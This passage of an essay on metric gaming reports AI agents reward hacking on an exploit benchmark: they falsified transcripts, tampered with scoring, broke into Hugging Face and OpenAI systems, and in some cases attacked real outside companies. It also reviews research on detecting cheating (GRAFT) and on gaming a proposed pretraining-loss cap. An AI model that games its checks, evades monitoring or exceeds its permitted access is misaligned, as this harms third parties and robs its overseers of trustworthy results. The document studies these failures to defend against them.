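Within hours, the agents also worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. They would have passed by submitting these flags. But because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to read the *transcript*, the record of their actions, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to make the cheat look legitimate, such as substituting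 an easier target, falsifying transcripts and tampering with the scoring.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

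### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
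| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts hardly distinguish one reason from the other. The classifier also assigned each agent a primary motive. For about 60% it was understanding the scorer or getting its code, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records.

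METR concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer. Its researchers had no time to closely inspect the classifications, which were made by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also consider the two main motives hard to tell apart, since the record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution but might also show how the scorer had judged that attempt. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

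The agents' situation is better evidence than the classifications. They already knew how to produce the right flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have helped them little. They still needed a way to get the answer past the check they expected. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, says that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). This argument does not cover every agent, because one with a solvable task could have used somebody else's genuine solution, which would have satisfied even a scorer that read transcripts.

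OpenAI instead emphasizes the agents' attempts to cheat "by finding the solutions online". But it also found that models tried to erase or alter their records to hide the cheating from the evaluator. OpenAI and METR both found plenty of reasoning about how to fool automated graders and very little about how to fool people. Their reports are not fully independent, since METR's data came from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on METR's findings.

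### What it is worth to know the grader

An example with invented numbers shows why information about a scorer can be worth so much effort. An agent has the flag for an impossible task, and thinks the scorer is equally likely to check only the flag or to read the transcript as well. Submitting the flag openly gives the agent a 50% chance of passing. Disguising how it got the flag gives it a 60% chance under either rule, because the disguise sometimes fails or breaks something. Without more information, its best chance of passing is therefore 60%.

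An agent that knew the rule would submit openly if the scorer checked only the flag, and would be sure to pass. Otherwise, it would use the disguise. Its average chance of passing would be 80%, compared with 60% for an agent that didn't know the rule. For 100 agents in the same position, that makes an average of 20 extra passes. An agent that gives up its own run to discover the rule loses only its 60% chance of one pass.

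Some of OpenAI's agents made a similar trade. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so no agent could watch its own grading. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the message board when the scorer ran, even though a malfunction could make the agents fail their tasks. One program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that had proposed the idea dropped its own, more ambitious attempt because it estimated that the attempt would help in less than 5% of cases and might do damage in more than 20%.

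An agent that will either solve the task as instructed or report that it can't has no use for the scoring rules, because it does the same thing whatever the scorer checks. An honest agent may have good reason to ask what standard applies, but these agents had been told the standard and were trying to find out how OpenAI would enforce it.

In Colombia and Kenya, scores became easier to game once people knew the formula. The OpenAI incident shows that keeping a formula secret can also backfire, because secrecy gives an optimizer a reason to search for it, possibly in someone else's systems.

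The real scorer was easier to fool than the one the agents imagined. The transcript check didn't count toward the score, but the agents spent days working as if it did. If they had known this, many might have submitted their flags on the first night, leaving OpenAI with inflated scores but perhaps no attack on another company.

### The break-in at OpenAI on 19 July

The agents remained active on OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

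OpenAI's August report probably describes the same episode, though it does not mention the settings or the grading code. Agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Unusual activity that day set off an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI realized that its agents might be behind the attack Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

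These agents reached the grading process itself, which the July 8–13 group had mostly failed to do. The evidence about their motive is weaker than for the Hugging Face attack, so reaching the grading process doesn't make this the clearest case of score-seeking. Grading code can contain expected answers as well as scoring rules, so an agent seeking either would have reason to look for it. Changing evaluation settings is harder to explain as a search for answers, though that depends largely on which settings the agents changed and why. METR's investigation stopped at July 13 and did not examine these agents' reasoning.

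### Anthropic's four incidents

Claude models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, though they apparently weren't looking for the scorer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July. In September Anthropic added a fourth and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. In each case a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

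| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 systems installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

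Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks they did so because they pursued the assigned task recklessly and, in some cases, interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no coordination between agents, no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

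Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which it edited the evidence a model saw and reran the model from a point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 had repeatedly said its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that they were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief explains little of what it did. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized it.

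### Score-seeking or task-seeking

An agent that wants the score, rather than only the flag, should keep working after it has the flag until it expects the grader to accept its answer. By this test, many of OpenAI's agents were seeking the score, because they had the right flags and kept working on how to get them accepted.

Anthropic's incidents do not provide the same test, because retrieving the flag was the assigned task and presumably also the way to score. A model that cared about either would have behaved the same way. These models did not look for the scorer, but that is weak evidence that they didn't care about the score, since they worked alone and Anthropic's account gives no sign that they expected a scorer to reject a correct flag. The phrase "reckless pursuit of the task" describes their behavior without establishing their motive.

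The argument that the OpenAI agents were seeking a higher score also has weaknesses. An agent that cared only about its own score would not give up its run to help others. Many of the agents that volunteered to do so considered themselves poisoned and had little to lose, but other agents also persuaded one with a very large remaining budget to sacrifice its run. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, then justified continuing without mentioning a score: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

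Habit may explain part of the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems both became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs against it. The agent instead broke into where OpenAI stored the program, copied the program and received a reward. A model that had learned to search nearby systems whenever a task seemed impossible might well have ended up at Hugging Face without aiming for a higher score. Habit is a less plausible explanation for the long effort to get around a transcript check, unless the model had encountered similar checks in training.

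After the incident, OpenAI also found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. This is encouraging for safety, but the models' motive remains unclear. The instructions may have made the limits matter more to the models, or may have changed what they expected the grader to accept, the same uncertainty that remained after the chess experiment.

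Most of METR's direct evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic had relied on the same kind of evidence in July, and later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from it. An experiment like Anthropic's would be more informative. Researchers could remove every suggestion that the scorer reads transcripts, then rerun the agents from just before they joined the attack. If the agents submitted their flags and stopped, concern about the score probably led them to Hugging Face. If they still joined, habit or the influence of other agents would be a better explanation.

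METR could not run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. The experiment is still possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the result might not hold for the model that led the attack.

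## Detecting cheating without training the model to avoid detection

The OpenAI agents in July tried to get past a transcript check that did not count toward their score. Developers could make such a check count during training by running a detector on every attempt and withholding the reward when it flags cheating. But training would then favour both honest work and cheating that the detector misses.

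Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20% of its attempts, cheats in a way the detector recognizes in 20%, cheats in a way it misses in 5%, and fails in the other 55%. The detector catches four fifths of the cheating when it is used only for monitoring. If training then gives flagged attempts no reward, honest solutions and undetected cheats both become more common. If their ratio stays at four to one until they are the only outcomes left, the model will solve the task honestly in 80% of attempts and cheat in 20%, and the detector will catch none of the cheating.

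The penalty did help, since 56% of the final attempts would be cheats without it. It helps less on harder tasks. If the model had started out honest in only 1% of attempts, 83% of its final attempts would be undetected cheats.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models trained against a detector learned to misbehave in ways it missed. But *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points to a few results suggesting that training against sufficiently strong and varied measures may be safe, though it describes the risk of hidden misbehaviour as very dangerous.

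### How GRAFT uses a verdict without changing the reward

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which stores what the model learns from flagged cheating in a part that developers can delete. It works as follows:

1. The developers freeze the model's existing parameters (its adjustable numbers) and add two small sets of new ones. They will keep one set and delete the other.
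2. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on. The grader rewards each attempt as usual, and the detector checks it for cheating.
3. If the detector does not flag the attempt, training adjusts both sets.
4. If the detector flags the attempt, training adjusts only the deletable set, but twice as strongly.
5. After training, the developers delete that set.

The model also trains with the deletable set switched off, usually on separate tasks that don't allow cheating, so that it learns to work without the set.

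The doubling in step 4 keeps the verdict from acting as a penalty. An unflagged attempt updates two sets of parameters, while a flagged attempt updates only one. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheating about half as strongly as unflagged cheating, and the model would gradually shift towards cheating that escapes detection.

With the doubling, a cheat earns the same reward whether or not the detector flags it. In the example, the model in training would produce 44% honest solutions, 44% detected cheats and 11% undetected ones. The detector would still catch four fifths of the cheating, and undetected cheats would be about half as common as under the penalty.

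Deleting one set of parameters should remove the detected cheating. It is less obvious why it would remove the undetected cheating, which adjusts the kept set too. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- A model that already earns its reward by detected cheating has little to gain from discovering another kind.
- If the deletable set has made cheating in general more likely, an undetected cheat is nothing new to the model and causes only a small adjustment.
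- That adjustment may mostly strengthen what the deletable set already contains.

The first reason fits their main experiment, in which the undetected kinds of cheating never took hold. It can't explain some of the other results, and the evidence for the second and third is limited.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, the model that Sahoo and Shenk trained on legal questions. The model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, for example 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It returned both its answer and the program that checked the answer, so it could cheat by changing the program. The researchers identified three kinds of cheating and enabled the detector to recognize only one. Preliminary training also made the model explore cheating more consistently.

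| Training | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Preliminary training only | 4.7% |
| Reward only, no countermeasure | More than half |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| GRAFT's added parameters, without using the detector | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalized model never cheated in the way the detector recognized, so a developer relying on the detector would have thought the model honest. The GRAFT model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. After the deletion, it solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version of the game that made cheating impossible, about as many as the best of the other methods. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked as well as GRAFT.

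In six simpler tasks, the researchers trained a model with 135 million parameters. Penalizing flagged attempts left high rates of undetected cheating. Discarding them did too, because training still reinforced the cheats that the detector missed. GRAFT left less cheating than any other method, though the model often did its task less well than one trained with penalties. This is a less clean test of GRAFT, because a fifth of the attempts used only the kept parameters and were penalized if flagged for cheating.

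The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they later instructed the model to cheat, the GRAFT version cheated on none of 99 tasks. The untrained model cheated on roughly 30%, and a version with the added parameters but no use of the labels cheated on roughly 80%. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low cheating rates, and the differences between them were unclear. The experiment shows that a few labels can be enough to remove a tendency to cheat. It did not test whether GRAFT withstands pressure to evade a detector, because the model was imitating fixed examples and training did not reward it for escaping notice.

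### What could still go wrong

GRAFT depends on detected cheating being similar enough to undetected cheating that deleting the first also removes the second. When the researchers swapped which cheats the detector caught and which it missed in one of the simple tasks, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The method can also fail if the model cheats so consistently that it never produces honest work to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the deletable set.

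Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their evidence comes from small models and simple detectors. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the detectors followed fixed rules with deliberate blind spots, whereas a company would probably use an AI model to read the attempts. The researchers also chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

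There may be no labelled examples of some new forms of cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related method that needs no labelled examples of cheating from the training run, but the method suppressed only about 63% of the hacking.

GRAFT removes the reward for escaping notice, but a model that understood the method and wanted its cheating to survive the deletion would still have a reason to hide it. The developers could also bring the problem back by training several GRAFT models and releasing the one with the fewest flags.

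### How often developers can consult a held-out measure

Every time developers use a held-out measure to choose what to try next, they risk fitting their choices to its errors. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about a subject takes a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. They can submit as many answer sheets as they like, but after each one they see only the total score.

The contestant could fill in every sheet by tossing a coin and keep the one with the best score. Or they could take all the sheets that scored above 50% and answer each question by majority vote among them. Each of these sheets is right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote combines those advantages. On new questions, either method would be right only half the time.

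| Sheets submitted | Score of the best sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that the error from majority voting grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore roughly doubles the error.

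An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who chose among 10,000 meaningless variables and checked each one against held-out data. The resulting prediction rule appeared more than 63% accurate when tested on the same held-out data, but its true accuracy was 50%.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. They prove that the published score is very likely to be within an error of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best submission so far. Going from 100 to 1,600 submissions raises this error bound by about 7%, but quadruples the majority-vote error on an ordinary leaderboard.

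The guarantee is weak for a test of this size, because the formula gives about 0.16 for 1,600 submissions, even before including an unspecified constant. The Ladder did much better in a simulation with 4,000 questions, where majority voting gained little more than picking the best random sheet would. But someone with several accounts can get more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for that case, but the number of questions it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

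Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the *reusable holdout*, lets analysts examine their training data freely but use the held-out data only through an algorithm. For each finding, the algorithm compares the results on the two sets of data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data beyond that agreement. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with some random noise. After a fixed number of such differences, it stops answering.

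With high probability, every answer is accurate to within a chosen margin until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the amount of held-out data, as long as the number of findings that fail the check grows more slowly than the square of that amount. The analyst can therefore confirm many sound findings while using little of the budget, but each unsound finding uses up some of it.

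Both guarantees cover only errors that come from testing on a limited sample of questions. A detector that misses some kind of cheating will miss it in a fresh sample too, so developers also need a measure that works differently, just as NAEP provided a separate check on the Texas and Kentucky tests.

### What to do when the detector finds cheating

Developers can still benefit from a test for misalignment without training on its results. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives the example of developers whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. Suppose their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If they discard every model that fails and try another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. They use the test only to choose which model to keep, so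 it doesn't influence how they train any of them.

The gain depends on how much more likely aligned models are to pass the test than misaligned ones, and on what share of models are aligned. In the post's example, if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Dwork and colleagues also show why the amount of feedback matters. If everything an optimizer has learned from a held-out measure fits into b yes-or-no answers, or *bits*, it could have learned at most 2^b different things, so the chance that the measure is misleading grows by a factor of at most 2^b. A check that would be misleading once in a million uses would be misleading at most about once in a thousand after 10 bits of feedback, and after 20 bits the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

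The table applies this count to a training run with 200,000 attempts and ten scheduled reviews.

| Response to the detector | What returns to the optimizer | Most feedback from the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize every flagged attempt | A verdict on each attempt, through the reward | 200,000 bits |
| Use GRAFT | A verdict on each attempt, through the choice of parameters to adjust | 200,000 bits, none in the reward |
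| Stop the run to investigate | A decision at each review, plus any changes the engineers make | 10 bits, plus the changes |
| Audit only at the end | Nothing during the run, then one decision about release | 1 bit |

Penalizing flagged attempts is the quickest way to discourage cheating that the detector recognizes, but it also creates the most pressure to evade the detector. GRAFT returns just as many verdicts, so the theorem doesn't protect it either. Any protection GRAFT has comes from keeping those verdicts out of the reward.

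The effect of stopping a run depends on what the engineers do next. If they correct a faulty task so that it no longer rewards cheating, the fix covers both detected and undetected cheating. If they instead keep adjusting the training until the detector stops flagging anything, this has the same effect as a penalty, only more slowly. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns that relying on the same tests through many rounds of trial and error creates selection pressure that undermines them.

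OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts people who can intervene. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Auditing only at the end of training keeps the detector most informative, but it lets cheating develop throughout the run. By then, retraining the model may be expensive, and its agents may already have done damage. If the developers revise the model after a failed audit and audit it again, the audits together also give them more than one bit of information.

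A company with several detectors can use them for different purposes. Ward and colleagues suggest using some for penalties and others for GRAFT, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful if kept out of it.

Limiting feedback gives less protection against a model that expects an audit. The July agents tried to defeat the transcript check even though they had never received a verdict from it.

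## The proposal to cap AI development by pretraining loss

In every case so far, the metric already counted towards a decision, or an optimizer believed it did. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text, has mostly been a research tool. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use it to agree on limits to development. Nobody has adopted such a limit yet, so any account of how companies would respond to one is a prediction.

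### How to calculate the loss

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and help people. Pretraining loss describes the model at the end of the first stage.

To calculate the loss, researchers give the model a text and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80. The least expected token contributes two thirds of the total, so a few bad predictions can raise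 the loss a lot.

Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. *Perplexity* is e raised to the loss. In the example it is about 2.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has used its own unpublished code as the test text and kept that code out of training. Notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code). While the number only guided research, OpenAI had little reason to distort it, because a misleading loss would have led its own researchers to choose the wrong designs.

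### What Pachocki proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that companies should adopt the measure for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

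In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki also expects that by then today's methods of auditing models will work less well, and models will be better at noticing that they are being tested or trained. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent pace, compared with nearly three years at the earlier pace.

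Pachocki therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

Under this plan, a company must stop when its loss reaches the limit and may continue once it meets the milestone. Both the loss and the milestone could become targets. A company at the limit could do the safety research, but it could also make its loss look higher or argue that a weak monitor is good enough.

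Pachocki names four weaknesses of the idea. The loss is hard to compare across companies, does not correspond to particular tests of what a model can do, and does not measure advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Several OpenAI employees told early critics that this was not yet a specific proposal and would be easy to adjust, so some objections to a simple cap may not apply to whatever the companies eventually agree on.

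### Progress that the loss does not count

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The drawback with the most evidence is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's figures. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index.

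| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Capability also varied, though less, among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

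The public index on which Anthropic based its own gives similar results. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o1 scores 142, compared with 128 to 130 for GPT-4o, depending on the version, and o3 scores 147, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The uncertainty ranges do not overlap in either comparison. The two indexes share a method and much of their data, but according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, their scores should not be compared directly because Anthropic added many benchmarks of its own.

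Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's score rose from 126 to 152 between those two models. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 might therefore have prevented little of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025.

Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies further towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder paid for speed puts less effort into careful work. A cap would instead shift effort away from what is measured, because it would limit progress on pretraining loss and leave companies free to improve their models in other ways. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning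 environments and sees evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This is consistent with the behaviour of the coding agents, which learned to cheat on tasks that rewarded cheating. But companies already invest heavily in reinforcement learning, and nobody has estimated how much more they would do under a cap.

They could also keep looking for better ways to pretrain models without using them yet, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. This unused progress is called an *overhang*. A company could apply everything it had learned at once and catch up quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it. Someone could also steal the methods and use them immediately.

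### How much a cap might slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* roughly estimates how fast capability grows when the loss stays the same. It covers 19 *open-weight* reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the release date.

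At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held under a cap, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

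The formula fits these models well, but Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap makes later training the main way to improve. Companies would then put more money and people into that training, so progress could be faster than the estimate. Progress could also be slower, because some open-weight developers may have improved their models by training them on the answers of stronger closed models, and a cap that covered everyone would leave them with less to copy. OpenAI's nearly flat loss up to GPT-5.2 suggests that a cap can have less effect than Ivanov's central figure implies, but pretraining has contributed more since early 2026.

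### Making a model look worse

Under this cap, a developer would want a worse score, whereas people who manipulate a metric usually want a better one. It is much easier to worsen a model's predictions than to improve them. Kaplan argues that companies could raise the loss by changing how they train or test a model, with almost no effect on its abilities.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give a probability of zero to every token containing that letter. A milder version would be harder to spot. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of 10⁻²⁰, each adds about 46 to the total loss, compared with about 1 for an ordinary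 token. This raises the average loss by 0.045, enough to hide three and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

Secrecy would also have to prevent deliberately poor scores, rather than inflated ones as in most tests. A company that knew which text would determine its loss could train its model to predict that kind of text badly while leaving everything else intact.

Some changes to training would be hard to classify. A company might train models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and end up with a higher loss on ordinary next-token prediction. It might have done this to evade the cap or because the method works better. Larsen and colleagues doubt that even a competent auditor could always decide what counts as gaming.

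Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks the loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. It does have one advantage over tests of finished models, which the models may recognize and deliberately do badly on. Researchers measure the loss before reinforcement learning has given the model any practice at pleasing graders.

### Errors that need no manipulation

Other objections would apply even if every company were honest. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same phrase equally well, each with a total loss of 3.6. The model that splits the phrase into four tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, while the one that splits it into six has a loss of 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing their per-token losses directly would make Anthropic's models appear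 closer to the limit than they are.

Measuring loss per character would remove this error, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. If the companies left the error in place, Anthropic could exploit it by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its loss. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for such changes, in which case some of its flatness could be an artefact.

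Each company also tests on its own code, so Kaplan says that only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that OpenAI's recent models may have improved at predicting code mainly because the company trained them on more of it. Ivanov found nearly the same result for code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, so Ord's concern is less likely to matter, at least for open-weight models.

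The hardest error to correct is in inferring a model's capabilities from its loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Even if loss were measured perfectly, a limit of 0.70 might therefore stop development after some dangerous ability had already appeared, or much earlier than necessary.

### The case for adopting it anyway

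Larsen and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They accept most of these objections and still support a cap. They consider a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss than today's models have for at least the next few months. Doubts about exactly where to set the limit don't trouble them much, because they think companies should slow down now anyway.

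Larsen and colleagues propose outside auditing to counter manipulation. Auditors would read the training methods and data, and could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. In the example of the letter Z, brief training on ordinary text would probably restore the missing predictions and reveal the true loss. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice flagrant gaming and companies to amend the standard as problems appear. They also consider a numerical limit less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

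They argue that what the loss omits makes the cap incomplete but not harmful, unless the cap displaces better measures. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. An overhang makes the cap counterproductive only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would support the cap more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

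This defence depends on an arrangement that does not exist yet. Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance, and a later essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan's reply does include evaluators working inside the companies. The rules could also be hard to amend, because companies that benefit from a loophole would have to agree to close it.

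Besides the loss, Kaplan wants to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring capability would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o1. But a company could lower its model's capability score by giving it little time to reason during the test, and a model that is good at evading monitors might hide that ability too. Frankel and Kartik's argument for giving a manipulable score less than full weight applies to all of these measures. One way to follow it would be to let any one measure trigger an outside review, without treating a good result on one as sufficient.

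### Planning for the limit to wear out

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers advice on designing such rules. It argues that every metric loses its value under enough pressure, so overseers should examine their own instruments as carefully as the AI systems they measure. The claim about every metric is too strong, since England's waiting-time targets and American state tests both stayed somewhat informative. The advice is still useful even if a metric only might fail.

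The essay recommends several separate measures, which suits the proposal and matches both Pachocki's "other measurements" and Kaplan's list. It also warns against combining measures into one score, which would hide trade-offs between them. That is a reason not to replace the loss with a capability index, which is a single score built from many benchmarks. Its recommendation to use several evaluators with different incentives would also help, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have an interest in how the limit treats their own models.

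The essay also recommends *sunset clauses*, under which a metric expires unless reviewers confirm that it still works. If a cap expired with its metric, companies would gain by letting the metric fail, so it would be safer to keep the cap in force until a replacement is ready.

Another of its examples addresses the difficulty of amending the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan that specifies in advance how an AI-enabled medical device may change and how its maker will validate each change. AI companies could similarly agree now on what evidence would trigger tightening or replacing the limit, before any company reaches the limit and knows which loophole it would want to keep.

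The essay's preference for procedures over predetermined numbers fits this proposal less well. A limit that companies enforce on each other has to be definite enough for outsiders to see when a company has crossed it. The companies could still follow a procedure for revising the number.

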